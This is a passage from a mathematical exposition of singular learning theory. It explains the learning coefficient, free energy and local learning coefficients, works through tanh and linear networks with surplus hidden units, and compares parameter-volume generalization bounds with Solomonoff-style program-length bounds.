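K = c₁w₁² + ⋯ + c_d′ w_d′²,

with d′ smaller than d. The volume is then proportional to ε^(d′/2) / √(c₁⋯c_d′), so 2λ = d′, the number of parameters that still affect the predictions. The idle direction need not belong to any single weight. If the truth in the two-weight network is y = x, the minima form the curve ab = 1. Moving along the curve changes nothing, and moving across it raises the loss quadratically. The network has two weights, but it has only one slope to learn, and 2λ = 1.

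The learning coefficient λ can also fall because the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. The simplest case is a single weight with K = w⁴. The only minimum is at zero, and changing the weight changes the loss, so the weight can't be deleted. Yet at ε = 10⁻⁸, V = ε^(1/4) is 1 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for K = w². Here 2λ is 1/2, which can't be a literal count of parameters. Murfet and colleagues concede that a fractional count may be disconcerting, but argue that 2λ is the only geometrically meaningful number of effective parameters. It seems safer to treat 2λ as a rate of shrinkage that equals a count in the minimally singular case.

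The loss w₁²w₂⁴ combines the two. Near a minimum with w₂ = 0 and w₁ away from zero, w₁ can vary freely and the loss rises as the fourth power of w₂. At ε = 10⁻⁸, about 95 percent of the settings within tolerance have w₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The loss w₁²w₂² instead rises quadratically away from either arm of the cross, and the point where the arms meet adds only the logarithm.

Unlike d/2, the learning coefficient depends on what the network has to learn. Graziani's unit with r = 2 has λ = 1/4 when the target is zero and λ = 1/2 for any other target it can represent exactly. A small a is enough to bring the output close to zero, because the unit squares a. To compute 3x², the two weights must satisfy the single constraint ba² = 3, and the loss grows quadratically as they move away from it.

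### Why the rank of the Hessian is not enough

The rank r of the Hessian, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically, correctly counts effective parameters only in the minimally singular case. At the origin, the Hessian of w₁²w₂² is the zero matrix, so the rank would give zero effective parameters. The online tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls this kind of answer ridiculous, since the loss is not constant. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ also has a zero Hessian at the origin, but its λ is half as large.

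The rank does limit the possibilities. The r quadratic directions contribute 1/2 each to λ. In the remaining d − r directions the loss has no quadratic term, and it cannot have a cubic one either, because a cubic would make it fall below the minimum on one side. It therefore rises no faster than a fourth power, and each of those directions contributes at most 1/4. Together,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4.

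Graziani proves the upper bound for networks whose units raise their input to a power, with d reduced by the number of directions in which rescaling the weights doesn't change the network's function. A minimum with 100 parameters and a Hessian of rank 40 can thus have a λ from 20 to 35, depending on the higher-order terms of the loss.

The same problem affects the common practice of measuring a minimum's flatness by the determinant of its Hessian. For a nondegenerate minimum, the determinant fixes the constant c in the volume law. At a degenerate minimum the determinant is zero, and, as *From Global to Local* (2025) explains, the second-order expansion behind the formula no longer determines how the volume shrinks. Curvature also depends on the units used for the weights. Measuring a weight in units ten times as large multiplies the second derivative by a hundred. Lau and colleagues prove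 that the exponent, by contrast, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables.

### Free energy and prediction error

After n samples, Bayes' rule gives each setting the weight φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)), before rescaling, where L_n is the training loss. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total weight:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

To see where λ enters, ignore sampling noise for a moment. The integral is then exp(−nL(w₀)), where w₀ is a best setting, times the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. A setting with an excess loss of 1/n keeps 37 percent of its weight. One with an excess of 10/n keeps 0.005 percent. So the integral is roughly the prior volume of the settings with K ≤ 1/n, and by the volume law this is a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

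F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The last term is random but stays bounded in probability as n grows. For a regular model, the coefficient of log n is d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. By that criterion, one should almost never choose a large neural network, because a million weights would add a penalty of 500,000 log n. Murfet and colleagues call this argument a serious mathematical error, since the criterion's derivation assumes a regular model.

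Sampling noise makes the proof harder because the noise in the training loss has to be compared with √K, and their ratio is 0/0 on the set of minima. Watanabe shows that the coordinates from the resolution theorem solve this problem too. In these coordinates, the ratio is well defined and tends to a Gaussian process, which affects only the bounded term of the free energy.

The formula requires that the samples be independent draws from one distribution, that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded region, and that the log-probabilities depend analytically on the parameters. ReLU units do not guarantee the last condition because they have a kink at zero. The formula also applies in the limit of large n. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the theory as inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite samples. Critics dispute whether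 real networks come close to the large-n limit.

The remaining condition is on the true distribution. The simplest assumption is realizability, which means that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe replaces it with a weaker assumption, relatively finite variance, which requires all the best settings to give the same predictions and the mean square of the excess loss on single examples to be at most a constant times the average excess loss.

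A coin shows what can go wrong when the condition fails. Suppose the coin is fair, but the model can only set the probability of heads to 1/4 or 3/4. Both settings have the same population loss. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, and the total losses of the two settings will differ by 100 × ln 3 ≈ 110. A term like log n ≈ 9 is too small to matter beside fluctuations of that size. Realizable models and regular models always satisfy the condition, but a model that is both singular and unable to match the true distribution generally does not. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data.

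Under these conditions λ also governs prediction. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all settings according to their posterior weights, and its population loss, averaged over training sets, is

L(w₀) + λ/n + o(1/n).

The formula for the free energy makes this plausible. The predictor's expected loss on the next sample equals the expected increase in free energy from n samples to n + 1, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. With λ = 10 and 10,000 samples, the excess loss is 0.001, compared with 0.05 for a regular model with 1,000 parameters.

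This law applies to the Bayesian average, but in practice people train a single setting of the weights. For the setting with the highest likelihood or the highest posterior density, the excess is C/n, where C equals d/2 in a regular model and is generally larger than λ in a singular one. Murfet and colleagues tested the difference on small networks by freezing the early layers after training and averaging over random samples of the weights in the last one or two layers. Even this partial averaging predicted better than the single best setting. Approximating the posterior by a Gaussian built from the Hessian gave errors at least ten times as large as those of the other methods.

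In Watanabe's theory, the training loss of the Bayesian predictor understates the population loss by 2ν/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. This quantity is separate from λ, so λ does not measure the gap either.

### The local learning coefficient

A network can have many minima of different shapes, but so far λ has described all the lowest-loss minima together. Lau and colleagues define a local version. They take a minimum w* and a ball around it small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. The volume of settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w* follows the same law, and its exponent λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

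For w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC is 1/2 at minima where w₁ = 0 and w₂ is not zero, because the loss there rises quadratically with w₁ and does not change when only w₂ varies. The LLC is 1/4 at every minimum with w₂ = 0. The global learning coefficient λ is the smallest LLC among the global minima, which is 1/4 here. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the volume around the minima with the smallest LLC shrinks most slowly and eventually makes up nearly all of the total. A local minimum with a higher loss also has an LLC, but it does not affect the global λ, because no parameter setting near it is within tolerance once ε is small enough.

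The free energy of the ball follows the same formula, with λ(w*) in place of λ, provided w* is at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the ball. Researchers can estimate the LLC of a trained network by sampling weights near its trained values.

Suppose a network has two separate regions with the same lowest loss and the same prior weight. In one region the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², with an LLC of 1, and in the other it is w₁², with an LLC of 1/2. As samples arrive, settings lose more weight the further their loss is above the minimum. For large n, the region with LLC 1 keeps a share π/(4n) of its prior weight, and the region with LLC 1/2 keeps √π/(2√n). The odds in favor of the lower LLC are therefore about 1.13√n, or 11 to 1 after 100 samples and 113 to 1 after 10,000. Both minima fit the data equally well, and the posterior moves toward the region with the lower LLC only because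 more of the settings around its minimum also fit the data well.

In general, the odds grow as n raised to the difference between the two LLCs, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The constant factors can outweigh this growth until n is large enough. If the prior had given the region with LLC 1 a hundred times as much weight, the odds would have become even only after about 7,900 samples.

*Patterning* (2026) uses the learning coefficient to determine which of several algorithms with equal loss the posterior favors. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. The paper derives exact local learning coefficients for a family of shallow networks and compares the regions where the networks memorize with those where they generalize.

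### When accuracy outweighs volume

If the two minima differ in loss, the terms nL and λ log n pull in opposite directions. Suppose a simple solution has an LLC of 10, and a complicated one has an LLC of 40 but a loss that is lower by 0.001 nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. The complicated solution gains 0.001 per sample and pays an extra 30 log n. The two balance when

0.001 n = 30 log n,

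which happens at n ≈ 386,000.

After 100,000 samples, the complicated solution's lower loss gives it an advantage of 100 nats, but its extra complexity penalty is 345 nats, so the odds favor the simple solution by a factor of about e²⁴⁵, or 10¹⁰⁶. After a million samples, the advantage is 1,000 nats and the penalty is 414, so the odds favor the complicated solution by about 10²⁵⁴ to 1. The odds reverse abruptly because each additional sample near the balance point shifts the log odds by about 0.0009. About 10,000 samples are enough to go from 100 to 1 for the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it. If the gap in loss were ten times smaller, the balance point would move to about 4.6 million samples.

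The figure of 386,000 is approximate because the calculation leaves out the bounded terms. If the constants in the two volume laws favored the simple solution by 50 nats, the reversal would come about 54,000 samples later. Sampling noise also shifts the reversal. When the more accurate solution is the truth, the difference in loss on a single example typically has a standard deviation of about √(2 × 0.001) ≈ 0.045. Over 386,000 examples, the standard deviation of the total grows to about 28 nats, equivalent to about 30,000 samples in either direction. The order of events is more robust than the sample size at which the reversal happens. With little data the posterior sits near the simple solution, and with enough data it moves to the accurate one.

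These results concern the Bayesian posterior. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as a central open question whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

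## What extra width costs: two networks worked through

Suppose the function to be learned stays the same while the network gets more hidden units than the function needs. The minimal size does not change, and d/2 grows by one half for every added weight. The learning coefficient λ also tends to grow, but much more slowly, and in some networks it stops growing. Two small networks, one with tanh units and one with linear units, show why. Exact values of λ are known for both.

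### Two tanh units for a one-unit task

A tanh unit multiplies its input x by an incoming weight b, applies the hyperbolic tangent (an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero), and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight a. The target here is tanh(x), which one unit computes with a = b = 1, and the data have Gaussian noise of variance 1 around it. A model with one unit has two parameters, so d = 2. Near a = b = 1, changing a affects the function differently from changing b, so the loss rises quadratically in every direction and λ = d/2 = 1.

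The larger model has two units:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x).

It has four parameters, so d/2 = 2. The second unit is unnecessary. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) recounts Sussmann's 1992 theorem that a tanh network can lose a unit without changing its function exactly when some unit has a zero incoming or outgoing weight, or two units have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite.

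In the two-unit model, the second unit can therefore be silent, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and either a₂ = 0 or b₂ = 0. The silent unit's other weight can take any value. The units can also be duplicates, with b₁ = b₂ = 1 and outgoing weights that add up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 3 and −2. All other solutions come from these by swapping the units or reversing the signs of both weights of a unit, which leaves its output unchanged because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

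These solutions form lines in the four-dimensional space of weights, and the lines meet. When the first unit alone produces the output (a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0), b₂ can move to 1 without changing that output. Then a₁ can fall gradually to 0 while a₂ rises to 1, with a₁ + a₂ = 1 throughout. The two units have then swapped roles, and the network has computed tanh(x) at every step. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) studies such paths in wider networks.

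### The loss near each kind of solution

The function is the same all along this path, but the shape of the loss around it is not. To see this, we expand f(x) − tanh(x) in small changes of the weights. Three functions of x appear in the expansion:

g₀ = tanh(x), g₁ = x / cosh²(x), g₂ = −2x² tanh(x) / cosh²(x).

They are tanh(bx) and its first two derivatives with respect to b, all at b = 1.

Take a silent unit with a₂ = 0 and b₂ = c, where c is not 0, 1 or −1. Change the first unit's weights to 1 + s and 1 + p, and let a₂ move away from zero. To first order,

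f(x) − tanh(x) ≈ s g₀ + p g₁ + a₂ tanh(cx).

These three functions cancel only if s, p and a₂ are all zero, so the loss behaves like s² + p² + a₂². The second-order terms, which contain sp, p² and a₂ times the change in b₂, are negligible beside the first-order terms. The loss is quadratic in three directions and, to leading order, does not depend on the fourth, b₂, so λ = 3/2. The calculation for b₂ = 0 with a₂ not zero gives the same value. Near the point where both weights of the silent unit are zero, the unit contributes roughly a₂b₂x, and the loss contains (a₂b₂)², the cross from the previous section. There λ is still 3/2, but the multiplicity m rises to 2.

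For duplicated units, write b₁ = 1 + u₁ and b₂ = 1 + u₂, and let both outgoing weights be nonzero. Then

f(x) − tanh(x) = s g₀ + p g₁ + ½(a₁u₁² + a₂u₂²) g₂ + ⋯,

where now s = a₁ + a₂ − 1 and p = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂. At first order, the two incoming weights matter only through the combination p. One can raise u₁ and lower u₂ so that p stays at zero, and then only the second-order term registers the change. With v = u₁ − u₂ for the gap between the two incoming weights, a little algebra gives

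a₁u₁² + a₂u₂² = (p² + a₁a₂v²) / (a₁ + a₂).

The p² term is negligible compared with the first-order term p, which leaves v². The loss therefore behaves like s² + p² + v⁴, and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. Terms of third and higher order do not change this, because each of them is a multiple of a₁a₂v² when s and p are zero. The fourth parameter, which divides the outgoing weight between the units, does not appear in this expression, so it adds nothing to λ.

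If both outgoing weights are 0.5, moving the incoming weights along the flat direction from 1 to 1.1 and 0.9 lowers the output at x = 1 from 0.7616 to 0.7584, an error of 0.0032. Moving them to 1.2 and 0.8 gives an error of about 0.0128. Doubling the gap therefore multiplies the error by about four and the squared error by about sixteen. By contrast, giving a silent unit with b₂ = 2 an outgoing weight of 0.1 produces an error of 0.096.

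At the end of the duplicated line, where a₂ reaches zero, the flat term becomes (a₂v²)². This has the same form as the loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the previous section, with λ = 1/4, so the total is still 5/4. As the two units trade places, the network computes exactly the same function, but the local geometry of the minima changes. The local learning coefficient starts at 3/2, drops to 5/4 when the incoming weights coincide, and returns to 3/2 when they separate again.

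The global λ is the smaller value, 5/4. Adding the second unit doubles the number of parameters but raises λ by only 1/4, whereas adding two parameters to a regular model would raise it by 1.

With enough data, the posterior favors duplicated units over a silent one, but the preference grows very slowly. The difference of 1/4 in λ multiplies the odds by a factor of order n^(1/4), and the logarithm from the cross at a₂ = b₂ = 0 divides them by a factor of order log n. At 10,000 samples, n^(1/4) is 10 and log n is about 9, so which kind of solution has more weight depends on the constants in the volume law.

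### A hundred surplus units

As a network gets wider, each further unit adds less to its learning coefficient. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a formula for the total and interprets it as a shopping problem. For silent units, the formula follows from a rough argument about volumes.

Suppose a network with one input and one output has S surplus units, all with incoming weights smaller than some number t. Since tanh(bx) = bx − b³x³/3 + ⋯, these units together add terms in x, x³, x⁵, and so on, of size at most about t, t³, t⁵, and so on. To keep the loss within ε, each term has to be smaller than about √ε. If t is small enough, the terms in high powers of x meet this requirement automatically, and each remaining term puts one condition on the outgoing weights. Making t smaller removes conditions but shrinks the volume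 of allowed incoming weights, which is proportional to t^S. The choice of t that leaves the largest total volume of allowed weights determines λ.

In Kurumadani's version, the S surplus incoming weights are allotted to the terms x, x³, x⁵ and so on, which require 1, 3, 5 and so on weights. Lower-degree terms are covered first, and a partly covered term counts as a fraction. The surplus units add half the number of covered terms to λ. With 100 surplus units, the weights cover exactly ten terms, since 1 + 3 + ⋯ + 19 = 100, so the units add 5 to λ.

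The terms require different numbers of surplus units when those units duplicate a unit in the target. The incoming weights now vary around 1 instead of 0, so every power appears in the expansion, and the original unit absorbs the first-order term. The remaining terms require 2, 3, 4 and so on surplus units. A single surplus unit therefore covers half a term as a duplicate and one whole term as a silent unit, which gives the 1/4 and 1/2 calculated above. Nine surplus units cover three terms in either case (2 + 3 + 4 = 9 for duplicates and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 for silent units). Beyond nine, silent units add less to λ than duplicates. The crossover depends on the activation function. For swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU whose series contains the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, it comes after 17 surplus units.

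The formula generally gives an upper bound. For tanh networks with one input, it matches the exact values that the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had published in 2009. For the one-unit target these are:

| Hidden units | Parameters | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 101 | 202 | 101 | 6 |
| 10,001 | 20,002 | 10,001 | 51 |

Once silent units are the option that adds less, the surplus adds about √S/2, so quadrupling the number of surplus units doubles the amount added. At 101 units, each surplus weight adds 0.025 on average. This average keeps falling as the network widens, but the total grows without limit.

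The penalty for extra width is small, but it matters when comparing networks. With 10,000 samples, log n is about 9.2, so the leading term of the free energy is 46 nats higher for the 101-unit network than for the one-unit network, which gives odds of about 10²⁰ to 1 in favor of the smaller network. The Bayesian information criterion uses d/2 as the coefficient of log n, which would make the difference 921 nats and the odds 10⁴⁰⁰ to 1.

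In these networks, λ also depends on how many units the target needs. Each needed unit has two parameters and contributes 1 to λ. In a network of 101 units, λ is 6 for a one-unit target and about 14.8 for a ten-unit target. Inferring the target's size from λ requires knowing the network's width, because a five-unit target in a network of ten units has λ = 6, the same as the one-unit target in a network of 101.

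These values are harder to interpret at tolerances that anyone would use. In the network with 100 surplus units, the best t is about ε^(1/40), which is 0.63 at ε = 10⁻⁸ and falls to 0.1 only at ε = 10⁻⁴⁰. The volume law describes the limit as ε goes to 0, and this network gets close to that limit only at extremely small tolerances. At ordinary tolerances, the share of good settings probably shrinks more slowly than ε⁶, because the highest of the ten powers hardly affect the output. The figure of 46 nats is therefore probably too high as well.

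### A linear network with surplus width

The second network is linear. It multiplies its input x by a matrix A to get the values of H hidden units, then multiplies those values by a matrix B to get the output, y = BAx. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. At any width, the network has the same effect as multiplying the input by the single matrix BA. The rank of BA, meaning the number of independent directions in its output, is at most H. The network therefore needs at least r hidden units to represent a target matrix of rank r, and r are enough.

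Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, found λ for every combination of sizes. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, reproduce the full formula, which has separate cases for unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. With N inputs and N outputs it reduces to

λ = N²/2 − (2N − H − r)²/8 while H + r is at most 2N,

plus 1/8 if H + r is odd. For larger H + r, λ stays at N²/2. The two-weight network y = abx from the previous section is the case N = H = 1, and the formula correctly gives 1/2 for it, whether the target slope is zero or not. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the values are:

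| Width H | Parameters | d/2 | λ, rank-1 target | λ, rank-5 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 9.5 | impossible |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 25.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 47 |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

One can recover these numbers by counting the independent directions in weight space that change BA; λ is half that count. At width 1 there are 20 weights, and multiplying A by any nonzero constant while dividing B by it leaves BA unchanged. This removes one direction, so 19 remain and λ = 19/2. For the rank-5 target at width 5, any invertible linear transformation of the five hidden units leaves BA unchanged if B undoes it. These transformations have 25 degrees of freedom, so 75 of the 100 directions remain and λ = 37.5.

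At width 10 with the rank-1 target, nine hidden units are surplus. After a change of coordinates, the surplus part of the network is a pair of 9-by-9 matrices, A′ and B′, whose product has to be zero. Setting all of A′ to zero would take 81 conditions. It is cheaper to let B′ have rank 4. That takes 25 conditions on B′, which then sends a five-dimensional space of hidden activity to zero. Each of the nine columns of A′ has to lie in that space, at four conditions per column, or 36 in all. The total is 61 conditions instead of 81. Adding the 19 for the target itself gives 80, so λ = 40, and the other 120 directions are idle. (A rank of 5 for B′ also gives 61 conditions, and this tie makes the multiplicity 2.)

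The redundancy again comes from silent units. A tanh unit has to be silent by itself, through its own incoming or outgoing weights, but in a linear network any mixture of hidden units can be silent, and there are many ways to choose the mixtures. The reduction of 2λ below the parameter count comes entirely from idle directions, so 2λ is a whole number that counts the parameters still in use. The 5/4 for the duplicated tanh units is not such a count, because part of the reduction there comes from a direction in which the loss rises slowly.

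Going from width 1 to width 10 adds 180 weights and raises λ for the rank-1 target by 30.5, or about 0.17 per weight. The next 200 weights raise it by 0.05 each. After that, extra width does not raise λ, and a network with a million hidden units still has λ = 50. λ has this ceiling because the network's function is determined by the 100 entries of one matrix, however many weights produce them. A tanh network has no such ceiling because it can compute more independent functions as it widens.

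### What λ forgets

The two right-hand columns of the table also converge. The rank-1 and rank-5 targets differ in λ by 28 at minimal width, 7 at width 10 and 0 at width 20. From width 20 on, λ is 50 for every target from rank 0 to rank 10. So if a linear network is wide enough, we can't infer how many hidden units its task needs, even from its exact λ.

The share of good settings can still differ between targets, but only through the constant c in the volume law. The smallest example has one input, one output and two hidden units, so the network computes y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. Here λ = 1/2 for every slope. If all four weights are independent standard normal draws, the slope s has probability density ½e^(−|s|). A random network is therefore about 20 times as likely to come close to a slope of 0 as to a slope of 3, and this ratio stays the same as the tolerance shrinks. Smaller slopes have larger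 shares, but this has little to do with minimal size. A slope of 0.01 needs a hidden unit and a slope of 0 needs none, yet their shares differ by only 1 percent.

In narrower networks, λ does depend on the rank, which makes it hard to use in practice. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that a statistician would use λ to find the rank, but must already know the rank to calculate λ.

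### Exact values for other architectures

In 2024, Aoyagi extended the linear result to networks of any depth. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains that the extension assumes the target is linear and has a rank the network can represent. Suppose every layer is ten units wide and the target has rank 1. A single matrix has 100 weights and λ = 50. With two matrices λ is 40, with three it is 36.5, and with nine or more it is 32. A network with 900 weights thus has a much lower λ than one with 100, although both can compute the same functions.

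λ also still depends on the target's rank as depth grows, though not as width grows. With nine or more matrices of this size, λ is 32 for rank 1, 45 for rank 5 and 50 for rank 10. This holds only if the layers are narrow. If every hidden layer has 20 units, λ is 50 at any depth and for any target. Aoyagi (2025) shows in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* that biases add only half the number of outputs to λ, which is 5 here. The hidden layers' biases add nothing, since the output biases can absorb their effect.

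The same paper divides the inputs of a ReLU network with one hidden layer into regions. The same units are active throughout a region, so the network is linear there, and the exact λ is a sum of values for linear networks. Some surplus units add nothing to λ. In one of Aoyagi's examples, both inputs are positive and one unit computes −x₁ − x₂ − 1 before the ReLU. The result is always negative, so the unit never switches on, and small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output. Such units are also common when weights are drawn at random. With two positive inputs and a prior that is symmetric around zero, at least one unit in eight has two negative weights and a negative bias, which is enough to keep it off. Such a unit does reduce the volume by a constant factor, but λ doesn't depend on constant factors.

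For tanh networks with several inputs, the exact results are more limited. *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (Aoyagi, 2019) gives values for groups of up to four silent units. One silent unit adds half the number of inputs or half the number of outputs, whichever is smaller, because setting either all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights to zero silences it. For larger groups, Kurumadani's formula gives upper bounds. With one output, 100 surplus units add 5 when there is one input, at most about 28.6 when there are three, and at most 50 when there are ten. The bound rises because more inputs mean more terms to suppress. With ten inputs, the formula does no better than setting the outgoing weights to zero, which adds 1/2 per unit, or only about 0.045 for each of the unit's eleven weights.

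These bounds are not always tight. For a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units, ten outputs and a target of zero, Kurumadani's formula gives a bound of 50, but the exact value is 37.5. According to the paper, broadly applicable formulas for three-layer networks are largely unknown. It leaves deeper nonlinear networks to future work.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) instead gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial loss in two parameters with rational coefficients. The paper applies it to deeper networks by reusing the same weights in every layer.

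Exact values can also be used to check estimates. For a linear network with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a rank-3 target, Liu and Suzuki obtained 6.33 by sampling, while the formula gives 6. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator of the local learning coefficient on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value. They also applied it to transformers, but those estimates can't be checked this way because no exact learning coefficient is known for any large transformer.

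## Parameter volume compared with Solomonoff's prior

Random programs and random network weights each define a prior over functions. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves the same kind of error bound for Bayesian learning with either prior. (AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of program length.) In each bound, the term that depends on the function being learned is the length of a program for the first prior and minus the logarithm of a volume in weight space for the second. Comparing the bounds raises the questions of how closely parameter volume corresponds to program length and how much of the volume term the learning coefficient λ accounts for.

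### The bound for programs

The learner sees inputs one at a time and gives a probability for each label, 0 or 1, before seeing it. A program μ, the source, sets the true probability of each label from its input. Losses are now in bits (logarithms to base 2), so a probability of 1/8 for the label that occurs costs 3 bits. The learner starts with equal weight on all programs of T bits and updates by Bayes' rule. If T is at least K(μ), the length of the shortest program for the source, then after any number of examples

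expected total loss ≤ K(μ) + Σ H(μ(·|xᵢ)).

H is the entropy of the label, the loss that remains even for someone who knows μ.

Suppose the labels are deterministic and the shortest program that generates them is 1,000 bits long. The entropy is then zero, and the total loss never exceeds 1,000 bits. Each time the learner gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 or less, the loss grows by at least one bit, so this happens at most 1,000 times, even over a billion examples.

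Giving equal weight to all programs of a fixed length favors functions that have short programs, because a short program can be padded to that length in more ways. Giving equal weight to all functions favors none of them, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that a learner with this prior learns nothing about inputs it has not yet seen.

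Solomonoff's unrestricted predictor is not computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents it as an attempt to meet two computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalization of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that the attempt fails. In the basic argument, given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. No computable predictor therefore succeeds on every computable sequence.

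Bushnaq gives up universality and admits only programs within fixed limits on time and memory. The bound then holds for every program μ* within the limits, with K(μ*) in place of K(μ) and the expected loss of μ* in place of the entropy. The learner's expected loss therefore exceeds that of the best program within the limits by at most a term set by that program's length. On a different machine, a program that took t steps may need on the order of t log t steps, and its memory grows by a constant factor. The bound also rises by the length of a program that simulates the old machine on the new one.

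### The bound for network weights

The network version starts with D real-valued weights and a uniform prior over a cube. A setting w gives label y the probability f(y|x, w) on input x. Pick any setting w* and any tolerance ε, and let W_ε be the set of settings w with

|log₂ f(y|x, w) − log₂ f(y|x, w*)| ≤ ε for every input x and both labels y.

The price of w* is minus the logarithm of the share of the prior that this set takes up:

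C(w*, ε, f) = −log₂ (volume of W_ε / volume of the cube).

After n examples, the Bayesian learner satisfies

expected total loss ≤ C(w*, ε, f) + nε + expected total loss of w*.

The proof takes four steps. First, the product of the learner's successive probabilities is the probability that it gave in advance to the whole sequence of labels. By Bayes' rule, this equals the prior average of f(y₁|x₁, w) ⋯ f(yₙ|xₙ, w). Second, no setting contributes a negative amount to the average, so leaving out all settings outside W_ε can only lower it. Third, inside W_ε each factor is at least 2^(−ε) times the corresponding factor for w*. The whole sequence therefore has a probability of at least

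2^(−C) · 2^(−nε) · f(y₁|x₁, w*) ⋯ f(yₙ|xₙ, w*).

The bound follows from taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the labels the source produces. The proof for programs is the same, except that a sum replaces the integral and ε = 0.

The bound can be loose, even for a model of a fair coin. The model has no inputs and a single weight between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability of heads, so w* = 1/2. For small ε, W_ε is an interval of width about 0.69ε. After 10,000 tosses, the bound is tightest at ε ≈ 0.00014, where C is 13.3 bits and nε is 1.4 bits. It therefore limits the learner's excess over the unavoidable loss to 14.7 bits, while the exact expected excess is 5.6 bits.

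A program's complexity penalty does not depend on the number of examples, n. With real-valued weights, the best ε shrinks as n grows, and C rises with log n. They differ because a single program has positive prior probability, while a single point in a continuous space has zero. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits and the prior gives all stored values equal probability, every setting of the weights has positive probability, and C is at most 16D bits.

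Unlike the free-energy formula, neither bound requires the inputs to be independent draws from one distribution. Bushnaq gives the example of an image classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors and then used on photographs of animals indoors. The bound covers both kinds of photograph if w* predicts well on both.

The bound limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. Suppose C + nε is 5,000 bits, and the learner sees 100,000 outdoor photographs followed by 1,000 indoor ones. The bound allows all 5,000 bits of excess loss to fall on the indoor photographs, at 5 bits each. It becomes informative about indoor performance only when there are many more than 5,000 indoor examples and the learner keeps updating on their labels, which a network with frozen weights does not do.

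### Worst case and average case

The set W_ε resembles the set used to define V(ε), the share of settings whose average excess loss is at most ε. C uses a stricter condition because it limits the largest discrepancy on any input. If w* reproduces the source exactly, every setting in W_ε has an average excess loss of at most ε bits, so W_ε lies inside the set used for V(ε), and C is at least −log₂ V(ε). Bushnaq supposes in passing that C tends to be smaller than −log₂ V(ε), contrary to this result.

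In the coin example with ε = 0.01, C is 7.2 bits and −log₂ V is 3.1 bits. The values differ because moving the weight by δ changes the log-probabilities in proportion to δ, but changes the average excess loss in proportion to δ². The region that C measures at tolerance ε is therefore about the size of the SLT region at tolerance ε².

Bushnaq asks whether C grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for small ε, with λ′ similar to the learning coefficient. It does in the simple case where there are finitely many possible inputs, each with positive probability, and w* never gives a label a probability of 0 or 1. For settings that nearly match w*, the largest discrepancy and the root-mean-square discrepancy differ by at most a constant factor. Apart from the logarithmic correction, this makes λ′ = 2λ, where λ is the learning coefficient for the target that w* computes. For the coin, λ is 1/2 and λ′ is 1, which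 is why the bound grows like log₂ n while the actual excess grows like ½ log₂ n.

The inputs matter as much as the measure of error. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports that a set of digit images has several pixels that no image uses. The weights attached to such a pixel are idle directions for V, but not for C if the set of possible inputs includes an image that lights the pixel.

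If the inputs are unbounded, C can be infinite. For example, a classifier might have one weight, w, and log-odds of wx for label 1. Any change in w, however small, causes a discrepancy greater than ε when x is large enough, so W_ε has no volume. If x is at most some large number R, C is finite, and doubling R adds about one bit to C. Bushnaq recommends leaving out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, because this can lower C and tighten the bound.

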